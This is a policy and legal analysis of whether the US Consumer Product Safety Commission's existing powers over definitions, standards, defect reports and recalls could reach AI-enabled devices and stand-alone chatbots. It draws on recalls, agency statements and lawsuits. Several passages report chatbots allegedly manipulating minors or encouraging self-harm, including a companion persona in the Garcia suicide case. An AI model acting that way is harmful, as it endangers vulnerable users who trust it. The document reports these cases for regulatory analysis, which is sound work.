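# Using the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to Regulate AI Products and Chatbots

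## The Consumer Product Safety Commission and its powers

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for protecting the public from unreasonable risks of injury from consumer products. Congress created it in 1972 through the Consumer Product Safety Act (CPSA), which is still its main statute. The Commission can set safety standards, require companies to report dangerous defects, and order recalls. It oversees roughly 10,000 types of product, from cribs to lawn mowers, according to *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a 2018 legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service.

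Some of those products now contain artificial intelligence, and companies also offer consumers standalone AI chatbots in apps and on websites. One proposal is to regulate both using the powers the Commission already has, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The agency's leadership argued against this in February 2026. The disagreement is mostly about a few words in the statute and what the Commission has to show before it can use each power.

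### Which products, and which injuries

Section 3 of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), as compiled on govinfo, defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" produced or distributed for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's "personal use, consumption or enjoyment", in a home, a school, recreation "or otherwise". The Congressional Research Service explains that the "personal use" wording covers products that people lease, receive as promotional gifts, or use because an institution bought them. Courts have generally read the definition broadly because the Act is a safety law. But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has interpreted "article" to mean a distinct article of commerce, and has required more than occasional sales to consumers. It is disputed whether a chatbot is an "article" at all.

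Congress excluded from the Commission's jurisdiction many products that other agencies regulate: tobacco, motor vehicles and their equipment, pesticides, firearms, aircraft, boats, food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices. It also excluded anything that companies don't customarily make for consumers, so the Commission can't regulate an AI tool sold only to banks. The medical device exclusion matters most here. It uses the definition in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. A companion robot marketed as a treatment for depression may therefore fall under the Food and Drug Administration's jurisdiction, while a nearly identical robot marketed as company for lonely people remains under the CPSC's.

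The harm must also fit Section 3's definition of "risk of injury", which is "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". Burns and injuries from swallowed magnets plainly qualify. The other contested point is whether mental or developmental harm does. The Commission may act only on "unreasonable" risks, a term Section 3 does not define. In practice, it weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost of prevention and any loss of the product's usefulness.

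### Mandatory standards and bans

Under section 7 the Commission can issue a mandatory standard, made up of performance requirements, warnings or instructions. It can't prescribe a design. (It could require a heater to switch itself off when it tips over, for instance, but not tell the manufacturer which switch to use.)

The Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing a mandatory one if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. Bodies such as ASTM International and Underwriters Laboratories publish voluntary standards, which companies, researchers and consumer advocates negotiate, often over several years. The Commission cannot prosecute a company merely for ignoring a voluntary standard.

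Section 9 sets the procedure. The Commission may begin with an advance notice that describes the risk and invites comments, existing standards and offers to write a voluntary one. It then publishes a proposed rule with a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, takes written and oral comments, and publishes a final analysis. To issue the rule it must find that:

- the rule is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury;
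- the rule is in the public interest;
- any voluntary standard that the industry has adopted either won't reduce the risk enough or won't attract enough compliance;
- the expected benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to the costs;
- no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

Anyone adversely affected by the rule, and any consumer or consumer organization, then has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The court can uphold the rule only if substantial evidence supports the Commission's findings.

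Rulemaking should take a little over a year, since the proposed rule is due within twelve months of the advance notice and the final rule within 60 days of the proposal. But the Commission can extend both deadlines for good cause, and the small number of finished rules is a better guide to its pace. The Congressional Research Service counted about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the CPSA between 1972 and 2018. Most date from before 1981, when Congress added the deference to voluntary standards and several of the procedural steps. A new standard applies only to products made after it takes effect, not to those already in people's homes.

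A ban under section 8 follows the same procedure, but the Commission must also find that no feasible standard would adequately protect the public. Outsiders can start the process for either kind of rule by filing a petition. The Commission must grant or deny it, with reasons, "within a reasonable time", but the statute sets no number of days.

### Imminent hazards

Section 12 lets the Commission go straight to a federal district court in an emergency, when a product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury", whether or not any safety rule covers the product. The judge can order public warnings, a recall, repairs or refunds, or have the product seized. The Commission doesn't have to compare costs and benefits before it sues.

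The Commission rarely uses this power over imminent hazards, although it looks formidable. The Congressional Research Service suggests this is because an imminent hazard is harder to prove than the "substantial product hazard" that supports an ordinary recall, and because the ordinary recall process leads to similar remedies.

### Reports from companies

The Commission learns much of what it knows about dangerous products from the companies that make and sell them. Section 15(b) requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report "immediately" once they have information that reasonably supports any of these conclusions: the product breaks a safety rule or a voluntary standard the Commission has formally relied on; it contains a defect that could create a substantial product hazard; or it creates "an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death". The last condition doesn't mention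 a defect, so a company could have to report a product that works exactly as its engineers intended.

The Commission's regulations treat "immediately" as within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. A company that isn't sure whether its information is reportable can investigate first, ordinarily for no more than ten working days. The public usually doesn't see section 15(b) reports, because section 6 requires the Commission to keep them confidential unless an exception applies, for example because the company consents, or because the Commission has filed a complaint, has accepted a settlement, or has reasonable cause to believe the product violates a safety rule.

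### Recalls

The Commission commonly uses "recall" to mean a range of corrective actions. To order one, it must find a substantial product hazard, which section 15 defines as either a violation of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, or a defect that creates such a risk because of its pattern, the number of units sold, the severity of the danger "or otherwise". A product can be dangerous without being defective; the Congressional Research Service gives the example of a hammer, which can break a finger. To decide whether a product is defective, the Commission considers how useful it is, how badly it can hurt people, who is likely to be hurt, and whether the risk is obvious or a warning could address it.

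Once it has made the finding, the Commission can order a company to stop distribution, notify the public, and repair, replace or refund the product. As with imminent hazards, it doesn't have to compare costs and benefits. Section 15 is therefore much easier to use than a section 9 rule, and it applies to products that consumers already own. When the Commission reviews a repair plan's effectiveness, it must consider whether the repair changes the product's intended functionality. This could matter if the repair is a software update that removes a feature people paid for.

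Ordering a recall can be slow because the Commission must first offer a trial-type hearing before a presiding officer, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court. In the meantime, the Commission can ask a court for a preliminary injunction to halt sales. In its case against Amazon over goods that other merchants sold through Amazon's site, the Commission filed its complaint in July 2021 and issued its final order in January 2025. Amazon sued in the federal district court in Maryland two months later. In late November 2026, the CPSC (2026) welcomed an order from that court in a "landmark" e-commerce case, presumably this one.

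The Commission and companies usually prefer negotiating to going through a hearing. Commission staff investigate, make a preliminary finding, grade the hazard A, B or C by the likelihood and severity of harm, and agree on a plan with the company. Under the Fast Track program, a company can skip the preliminary finding if it starts work on a recall almost immediately. The CPSC (2026) described the recalls it announced on November 19, 2026 as "conducted in cooperation with the firms", and published separate safety warnings alongside them. Negotiation works well when the company accepts that the Commission has jurisdiction over its product, but a company that disputes this has good reason to insist on a hearing.

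### Lawsuits over deaths and grave injuries

Section 37 adds a duty to report lawsuits, whether or not anyone judges the product defective. A manufacturer must report if at least three lawsuits over death or "grievous bodily injury" involving the same model of a consumer product end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a fixed two-year period. The report is due within 30 days of the third settlement or judgment. The two-year periods have run consecutively since January 1, 1991, so the current one ends on December 31, 2026. The report is confidential, isn't an admission of liability, and needn't disclose what the manufacturer paid.

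The listed grievous injuries are almost all physical, such as amputation, disfigurement, severe burns and electric shock. But the list also includes injuries "likely to require extended hospitalization", and a death counts however it occurs.

### Children's products and the toy standard

Congress tightened the rules for children's products in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, after a year when companies recalled millions of products, many of them toys from China. A children's product is one designed or intended primarily for children aged 12 or younger. To decide whether a product qualifies, the Commission considers the manufacturer's statements, the packaging and advertising, whether consumers commonly recognize the product as meant for children that age, and its staff's age guidelines.

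For most consumer products under a safety rule, the manufacturer can run its own tests and certify that the product complies. For children's products, section 14 requires the manufacturer to send samples to an accredited outside laboratory before the product goes on sale, and to certify compliance based on the results. The manufacturer must repeat the testing periodically and after any material change in design or manufacturing. Very small producers get some relief. The laboratory tests only for compliance with existing rules, so a toy can have a valid certificate despite a hazard that no rule addresses.

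The main rule for toys is ASTM F963, an industry standard that the 2008 act made mandatory. It covers physical hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, magnets, batteries, noise, flammability and toxic elements. In autumn 2026, for example, the seller GBYMIUY recalled sets of magnetic stick figures because they violated the mandatory toy standard and children could swallow the magnets, according to CPSC's *GBYMIUY Recalls Magnetic Stick Figure Toy Sets*.

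The toy standard is also easier to change than an ordinary rule. When ASTM revises it, the new edition becomes binding 180 days after ASTM notifies the Commission, unless the Commission decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. Court review is also lighter, because section 11 exempts toy standards from the requirement that substantial evidence support the section 9 findings. The toy standard is therefore probably a more promising route to a federal rule on AI toys than section 9.

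### Penalties

Section 19 prohibits failing to report, selling a product that violates a rule, and disobeying a recall order. Section 20 sets base maximum civil penalties of $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series of violations. The Commission adjusts these amounts for inflation every five years, and in December 2021 it raised them to $120,000 and $17.15 million. Since each unit sold can count as a separate violation, a company can reach the $17.15 million maximum with 143 units. The next adjustment was due by December 1, 2026, for violations after January 1, 2027.

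Penalties sometimes come close to that limit. In 2026, Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to immediately report a fall hazard in its treadmills, according to the CPSC. That amount is substantial for an exercise equipment maker but very small for a large technology company. Knowing and willful violations can also bring up to five years in prison.

State attorneys general can sue to stop sales of products that break a federal rule, and private parties can sue to enforce rules and recall orders. These suits are little help where the Commission has issued no rule or order. People injured by a product can still bring ordinary product liability claims under state law, and compliance with a Commission rule is not a complete defense.

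### The agency in late 2026

The CPSA provides for five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The three current commissioners are Acting Chairman Peter Feldman, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze. Sessions took office on August 19, 2026 and Lorenze on September 8, which restored the quorum, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). With three members serving, two make a quorum. Feldman had been the only commissioner since August 2025, so the leadership took its February 2026 position on AI without a vote of a multi-member Commission.

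The vacancies date from May 2025, when President Trump fired the three Democratic commissioners, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr. Section 4 permits removal only for "neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". Matthew Maddox, a district judge in Maryland, reinstated them, but in July 2025 the Supreme Court let the removals stand while the case continued. InkFreeNews' *Supreme Court Lets Trump Remove Consumer Product Safety Regulators* (2025) reported that Justice Kavanaugh suggested then that the Court might overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that protected members of such commissions.

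On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, that such limits on removal are unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the CPSC firings on September 22, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026), and Maddox closed the case on November 30. The text of section 4 hasn't changed, but a commissioner can now be fired for reading the CPSA more broadly than the President would like.

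The Commission might not remain a separate agency. The administration's 2025 budget proposal would have moved its functions into the Department of Health and Human Services. Abolishing the Commission would take an act of Congress, because section 4 of the Consumer Product Safety Act establishes it. In late November 2026, it was still operating under its own name.

The Commission is small. It had about 560 employees and a budget of $126 million in fiscal 2017, and its budget was roughly $151 million in fiscal 2024. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that after more than a year of subsequent staff cuts, former employees feared the agency was weaker than ever. Feldman disputes this and points to record enforcement results. The agency seems less interested in making new rules. On September 21, 2026, it deleted a batch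 of obsolete regulations under a presidential order on deregulation (CPSC, 2026).

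## The case for using these powers on AI devices and chatbots

The case is strongest for physical products. A robot vacuum is a consumer product, and nothing in the CPSA suggests that it stops being one when the manufacturer adds AI. Most people who want the Commission to act on AI start with devices like this, and only some extend the argument to chatbots used through an app or a website.

### AI inside ordinary products

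Commission staff were working on this before ChatGPT existed. In May 2018, the Commission held a hearing on the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday products that connect to the internet, and thirteen organizations testified. In CPSC's *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (2019), staff worried about "hazardization", in which a product is safe when someone buys it but becomes dangerous later because its software or data changes. They thought hackers, faulty third-party software, faulty manufacturer updates, and consumers' own modifications could cause this.

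Staff gave everyday examples, such as a manufacturer's update that disables a gas range's temperature limit, or a robot vacuum that loses its way because of a badly designed third-party app and falls down the stairs onto a small child. In cases like these, staff expected to look for the defect that allowed the change. They also gave a harder example, in which a GPS watch leads its wearer into a hazardous area after a faulty update, and the wearer falls. The watch causes the injury indirectly, by giving bad information that a person acts on, which is also how a chatbot would usually hurt someone. Staff described the watch case as a challenge and didn't resolve it.

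Staff did set some limits. They considered privacy and data security outside the Commission's role unless these issues came with an unreasonable risk of injury. They also considered the Internet of Things "an enabling technology", not a consumer product, so they would regulate the gas range but not its connectivity. Applied to AI, that approach supports jurisdiction over devices but gives little support for jurisdiction over a chatbot that isn't part of one.

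The Commission made AI a priority for fiscal 2021, and more than 200 people attended a staff forum that March. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), published in May, states that no statute specifically authorizes the Commission to regulate AI. But it argues that products with AI built in are "within the agency's statutory authority" because the CPSA and the agency's other statutes authorize it to regulate consumer products. This argument seems sound, as the CPSA doesn't exempt any particular kind of component.

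Staff also proposed a four-step framework for evaluating such products. Take an imaginary space heater that learns when a family is usually at home:

1. Screen the product for AI. Students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, working with staff, suggested that a system is capable of AI if it has data sources, algorithms, computation and connections. The heater has all four (so do a great many products that nobody would call intelligent).
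2. Assess what the AI does. Here, it decides when to turn on the heat.
3. Analyze how people might foreseeably interact with the product, and what could follow. The heater might switch on in an empty house while a blanket is lying over it.
4. Monitor how the product changes. After a winter of learning, the heater might behave differently from the one that the laboratory tested.

The last step differs most from ordinary product testing. Staff warned that they would struggle to reproduce accidents consistently if products kept changing. Even before the recent staff cuts, they also expected to have too few people with AI expertise. The report has no legal force, and a notice on it states that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted it.

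### Recalls that work by software update

Companies already repair recalled devices by changing their software. One early example is the Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm. Its Nest Wave feature let people silence some alerts by waving an arm near the alarm. Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 of the alarms on May 21, 2014, because activity nearby could stop them from sounding immediately, according to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014).

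The repair was an update that turned Nest Wave off. Alarms that were online and linked to a Nest account received it automatically, and their owners only had to check that it had worked. Other owners first had to connect their alarms. Full refunds for all 440,000 alarms would have come to about $57 million, so the update presumably saved the company a lot of money.

The Nest Labs alarm is a useful precedent for AI because its wiring was apparently fine, but it misinterpreted what people near it were doing. Nest Labs had received no reports of incidents, injuries or property damage, so nobody had to be hurt first. The repair removed a feature that customers had paid for, as a chatbot company would if it had to switch off a romantic persona.

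Later recalls have been larger or have followed accidents. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Top Load Washing Machines Due to Fire Hazard* covers about 663,500 washers that could short-circuit and overheat. Samsung had received 51 reports of smoking, melting, overheating or fire, and three people had reported injuries from smoke inhalation. Online washers downloaded the repair automatically, and owners of the others could ask for a free plug-in dongle.

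Companies issued at least two more such recalls in August 2026. Goal Zero recalled about 46,200 portable power stations after four reports of fire, overheating and smoking, and offered an update to their firmware (built-in software), according to CPSC's *Goal Zero Recalls YETI 3000X Power Stations* (2026). Vanderhall recalled about 210 electric off-road vehicles that could keep accelerating after the driver released the pedal. CPSC's *Vanderhall North America Recalls Brawley GTS Electric Recreational Off Highway Vehicles* directs owners to install firmware version 7.1.0.

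When a company refuses a recall, the Commission can warn the public itself, as it did with the Onewheel, a self-balancing electric skateboard. In November 2022 it told people to stop using every model and noted four deaths. The manufacturer, Future Motion, had refused a recall and rejected the warning, according to MPR News' *All Onewheel e-skateboards are recalled after reported deaths* (2023). Ten months later the company agreed to recall 300,000 boards, which could stop balancing if riders exceeded the boards' limits. An update made the boards buzz as riders approached those limits. Two older models couldn't take the update, so their owners got a partial refund as store credit after disposing of the board, according to CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* (2023).

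These recalls show that a software update can serve as a repair, and the Nest and Vanderhall cases suggest that a product can be defective because of how it behaves. But none of the notices mentions AI, and in the washers and power stations, software may have been only the fix for an electrical problem. Judging the behavior of a model that learned from data would be new for the Commission, though the procedure would be familiar.

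### From devices to chatbots

Some commentators and officials have named the Commission among the existing bodies that could deal with AI. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that policymakers spend too much time on the dangers of AI that works and too little on AI that doesn't. They write that once a system simply fails to do its job, "suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". They list the Commission alongside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the agencies for vehicle safety and consumer finance, and mention its power to set standards, require certification and bring about recalls. They describe its remit as physical injury.

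Raji and colleagues' argument applies better to broken products than to manipulative ones. A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking until 3am may be working as its designers intended. The CPSA can reach beyond broken products, because neither the duty to report serious risks nor the power to set standards depends on a defect.

Officials at the Commission have also wanted it to act on AI. At the CES technology show in January 2024, an industry representative pointed out to Alexander Hoehn-Saric, then the chair, that Congress had last amended the statute in 2008. He replied that the agency was "doing a lot of good work with the statute we have", as ETCentric's *CES* (2024) reported. Boyle (2025) went further in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act*, two months before President Trump fired her. The bill is about the Commission's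 own use of AI, but she also wanted the agency to identify risks in AI products, warn the public and help set standards. She was particularly concerned about "AI products, including toys, that simulate human companionship" and could manipulate children and teenagers.

Boyle's wording is broad enough to cover a companion app, but she didn't say the Commission has jurisdiction over one. Most of her statement is about "products that incorporate AI", which sounds like the 2021 staff position.

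The simplest argument for going further is that companies offer chatbots to the public much as they do other consumer goods. They call them products, advertise them, charge for them and decide when they are ready for release. On this view, if the government checks whether toasters are safe, it should also check chatbots that millions of children use. A federal court in Florida accepted part of this reasoning in a private lawsuit, treating the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025). Slides on chatbot liability from George Mason University (2026) give the Commission as their example of regulatory oversight. This support is fairly thin. A company calling its software a product doesn't settle what Congress meant by "article" in 1972, and neither Boyle nor Raji and colleagues work through how the statute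 would apply to a chatbot without a device.

### Product safety as a model for new laws

Other writers favor product safety law but want Congress to pass more of it. That does not make them supporters of using the Commission's current powers.

In the Brookings Institution policy brief *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) proposes requiring companies to prove AI companions safe before launch and letting a regulator recall those already in use. She argues that the bills described as bans on companion chatbots for minors are really recalls, because a company could return to the market with a safer design. She says that most recalls are voluntary, but that companies cooperate because they know the regulator could force them to.

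Her section on recalls never mentions the CPSC. Her examples of agencies with recall authority are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and she writes that "no equivalent authority currently exists for AI companion bots". She would give that authority to the FDA, the FTC or a new body. If the CPSA already covers chatbots, she is wrong that no such authority exists. Her brief isn't strong evidence that the CPSA doesn't cover them, since she leaves a full assessment of the agencies for later. But it suggests that the idea of using the CPSC hasn't caught on even among people who want recalls.

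Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, cites the Consumer Product Safety Act as a case where Congress acted to prevent injuries instead of leaving them to lawsuits. She wants Congress to do the same for chatbots by requiring developers to take reasonable steps to protect minors. In her view, chatbots "remain largely unrestricted" while physical toys must meet safety standards. Her argument relies on the Act as a good precedent and does not depend on whether it applies to chatbots.

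### If a chatbot were a consumer product

If the Commission and the courts accepted a stand-alone chatbot as a consumer product, each of the Commission's powers would have some effect in cases of death or serious bodily injury, though some would fit awkwardly. Such cases avoid any argument about emotional harm.

#### Defect reports

The duty to report would probably matter first. A chatbot company would have 24 hours to report once it had information pointing to an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. That information might come from a grieving parent or from the company's own safety team reading chat logs.

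For an ordinary product, a full report describes the product and the suspected defect, lists known injuries, gives the number of units and the dates of sale, and explains what the company plans to do. A chatbot company would need to identify the version of the AI instead of a model number, along with the hidden instructions and filters it was running at the time, because changing any of these can change the replies. It would report the number of accounts instead of units, and its evidence would be transcripts, test results and a record of what it changed afterwards.

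Deciding when a bad reply amounts to a defect would be harder, since every chatbot gives some bad replies. A chatbot that held 50 million conversations a day and encouraged self-harm in one per million would do so in 50 conversations daily. Severity and the number of units count under section 15, so a very low failure rate might not protect the company.

Distributors and retailers must report too, and app stores might count as one or the other. The Commission has already pursued Amazon over goods from other merchants, but Amazon, unlike an app store, handles physical packages. If app stores did count, they would also have to stop selling a recalled chatbot, because federal law prohibits the sale of recalled products. Bernstein wants new legislation that would use app stores in a similar way. She also wants companies to report shifts in how people use their chatbots, such as changes in the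 hours they spend with them. Section 15(b) wouldn't require that unless the figures pointed to a hazard.

#### Recalling a hosted model

Most people use chatbots that run on the company's servers, so users would have nothing to send back in a recall. The company could repair a chatbot by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, adding a filter or turning off a feature such as long-term memory. It could replace the chatbot by moving everyone to an older version. It could also refund subscription fees, but that wouldn't help people who use the chatbot for free.

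If no repair was ready, the company could take the chatbot offline. CPSC's *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems* (2025) describes a rough parallel, a recall of about 10,500 home batteries in which Tesla remotely discharged batteries to make them safer until it could replace them. In an emergency, the Commission could ask a judge under section 12 to order a shutdown.

A hosted chatbot would be easier to recall than almost anything the Commission now handles. The company could repair it for every user at once, without dongles or store credit. Bernstein makes this point with the example of cars, which manufacturers now often repair over the air while the vehicle safety agency monitors them. Models that people have downloaded to their own computers are the exception, because the company can publish a safer version but can't change the old copies.

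Easy repairs can also go unreported. CPSC staff worried in 2019 that a manufacturer might correct a defect over the internet and never notify the public or the agency. A recall would force a chatbot company to explain what had been wrong. But one commenter after the 2018 hearing didn't want companies to issue a recall notice for every security patch, and the same objection applies to chatbots. If every safety adjustment were a recall, the notices would arrive constantly and people would stop reading them.

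Repairs could also upset people. Bernstein notes that some adults in relationships with AI companions were very distressed when companies changed the bots' personalities. A company could reasonably ask the Commission to take this into account, since the Commission must consider a product's intended functionality when it reviews whether a repair has worked.

If the company refused a recall, the Commission would need to hold a hearing before it could order one. It could issue a public warning in the meantime, as it did with the Onewheel. A warning might be its most practical tool against a chatbot, particularly if parents and schools paid attention.

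#### What a standard could test

Under a mandatory standard, testers would measure how the chatbot performs. For example, they could pose as a suicidal user and count how often the chatbot gave instructions for self-harm. They could use long conversations as well as single questions, and repeat the tests after each major update. The standard could also require a notice that the user is talking to a machine, but it couldn't specify a training method.

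Testing chatbots would require statistics unfamiliar to a toy laboratory. A small part either fits inside the test cylinder or it doesn't, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the standard would need to set a maximum failure rate. If a laboratory ran 3,000 realistic test conversations without a failure, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. For the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, it would need about three million such conversations.

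The Commission would then have to make the section 9 findings. A general-purpose chatbot isn't primarily for children, so the rule on outside laboratory testing usually wouldn't apply, and the chatbot's maker could run the tests itself.

The Commission would also have to decide when a company "makes" a chatbot, because a new standard covers only products made after it takes effect. If every new version counts as a new product, the standard would reach most users soon after the next release. If not, a company might keep updating an old chatbot for years without having to comply.

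#### Lawsuits over deaths

Section 37 could apply to chatbots quite soon, if they counted as consumer products. Families have sued over deaths by suicide that they blame on chatbots. Three settlements or judgments for the families over the same model of chatbot during 2025 and 2026 would trigger a report.

The timing could be arbitrary, since two settlements in December 2026 and one in January 2027 would not count as three, because a new two-year period starts on January 1, 2027. An attempted suicide would count only if it caused one of the grievous injuries listed in the statute.

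The word "model" would cause more trouble. Section 37 distinguishes models by characteristics that could affect safety, including their design, warnings and user population. A company that updated its chatbot between deaths could argue that the lawsuits involved different models, so it had nothing to report. The families could answer that the app and persona were the same, and that none of the updates had made the chatbot safer.

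## Whether a chatbot is a product and its harm an injury

A chatbot company facing a recall would probably first argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction, and it could quote the agency's own leader. On February 13, 2026, Acting Chairman Feldman replied to three senators who had written to him about AI in toys. He argued that the CPSC is neither equipped nor authorized to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, according to Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026). He repeated the argument three days later at Toy Fair, an industry trade show, in a speech the agency published as *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026).

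In the speech, Feldman said that the agency's mission of preventing injury "has always meant physical injury", and that the CPSC is "not a content regulator". He also ruled out physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". Going beyond physical hazards, he said, would be "a novel expansion of the agency's mandate" and might exceed the authority Congress gave it.

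There are good reasons for Feldman's reading. The Commission has spent fifty years on fires, falls, poisonings and choking. If distress counted as an injury, it's hard to see why the Commission couldn't also recall a frightening film, or a video game that people play too much. Feldman's reading avoids that result, and Congress could still give a better-suited agency the job of dealing with distress caused by chatbots.

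Feldman also conceded that the Commission has "clear and sufficient statutory authority" over toys that contain AI and create an unreasonable risk of physical injury, and said that it watches for hazards in other AI-enabled products. He reminded toy makers of their duty to report harm under section 15(b). His position on AI in devices is therefore consistent with the 2021 staff report. His speech doesn't discuss stand-alone chatbots. Neither the speech nor the letter is a rule, so a later Commission could take a different view without going through section 9 rulemaking.

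### Is software an "article"?

The definition of a consumer product includes component parts, so it clearly covers software inside a device, such as the code in a smoke alarm. It probably also covers the AI model behind a talking toy, even if the model runs in a distant data center, because the toy can't work without it.

A downloaded app is harder to classify. The user has a copy on a phone and can delete it, and the company distributes it much as it would once have sold a disc. But in ordinary speech an article is a physical thing, and the Federal Circuit read the word that way in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015). A company had sent digital models of teeth over the internet from Pakistan to Texas for use in making dental aligners. The court held that "articles" in the Tariff Act of 1930 means material things, so the trade commission couldn't block the files. A court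 could distinguish the case because the CPSA is a safety law with a different purpose, but a chatbot company would surely cite it.

A hosted chatbot is the hardest case to classify as a product. The model stays on the company's servers and the user receives only its replies, so it resembles a service such as a telephone advice line.

The best reply to the objection that users never possess the model is that a product can be a consumer product even if people never own it or take it home. In *CPSC v. Chance Manufacturing* (1978), a federal district court held that an amusement park ride was a consumer product because its maker built it for consumers' recreation, although consumers never bought one, according to the legal blog Retail Consumer Products Law. The CPSA's definition now covers mobile rides but not those permanently fixed to a site, according to the text on govinfo. *Chance* doesn't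 help with the objection that a model isn't a physical thing, because an amusement park ride is one.

Two older cases concern another limit of the definition, the wiring that people buy as part of a house. In *Kaiser* (1978), the Third Circuit read the Commission's power over such components broadly. In *Anaconda* (1979), the D.C. Circuit was more cautious. Its "distinct article of commerce" test requires significant marketing to consumers, and the court worried that the Commission would intrude on local building codes.

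ChatGPT and Character.AI would easily pass the marketing part of that test, since their makers promote them to the public under their own names. A model that a bank licenses and builds into its help line looks more like the wiring in the two court cases. But the wiring was metal, so neither court had to decide whether something intangible can be an article. Retail Consumer Products Law notes a 1974 opinion by the agency's general counsel that doubts should be resolved in favor of jurisdiction. However, that opinion concerned the agency's own power and was written long before chatbots were offered to the public.

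The Consumer Product Safety Act probably doesn't exclude a chatbot just because it is free. The "personal use" part of the Act's definition of a consumer product doesn't require a sale, and distribution in commerce includes introducing a product into commerce as well as selling it. If the Act doesn't cover a free chatbot, it will be because the chatbot isn't an "article" under that definition.

The case for jurisdiction is strong for software in a device, arguable for a downloaded app and weak for a hosted service. One odd result is that the Commission might have jurisdiction over a talking teddy bear but not over a website where the same model gives the same reply.

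### What courts have held in injury lawsuits

People who argue that chatbots are products usually cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, relying on the theory that software is not a product, which McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe as the prevailing one.

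On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and ways to report problems. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component-part maker because the app allegedly contained its technology.

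The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between app and ideas "illusory", because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. This seems right about a persona that tells a teenager it loves him, which is a design choice but consists almost entirely of what the chatbot says, and wrong about an age check, which is easy to separate from the conversation.

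*Garcia* is also a preliminary ruling. The judge had to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true, so nobody had proved that the app was defective or caused the death. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that Conway refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal. Google and Character Technologies later agreed to settle lawsuits involving underage users, including two teenagers who died by suicide, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. An appeals court may therefore never review Conway's reasoning.

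The larger legal dispute is now over ChatGPT. On February 3, 2026, a California judge granted a request to coordinate lawsuits against OpenAI in an order headed *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026). That heading is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026). A federal judge has refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit while the state cases proceed (Daily Journal, 2026), so state and federal courts could reach different answers.

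OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Courts had apparently not settled the point by early December 2026.

Plaintiffs can win without a ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* still had to argue that such features should count as products. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

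Even a final ruling that ChatGPT is a product wouldn't settle what the CPSA means. Product liability is mostly state common law, which judges can extend when technology changes. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) urges them to drop the old tests of whether something is tangible and whether it is a service, and to treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Judges could adopt her test in common-law cases, but when they interpret the CPSA they have to determine what "article" meant when Congress wrote it in 1972, regardless of the scale of the harm.

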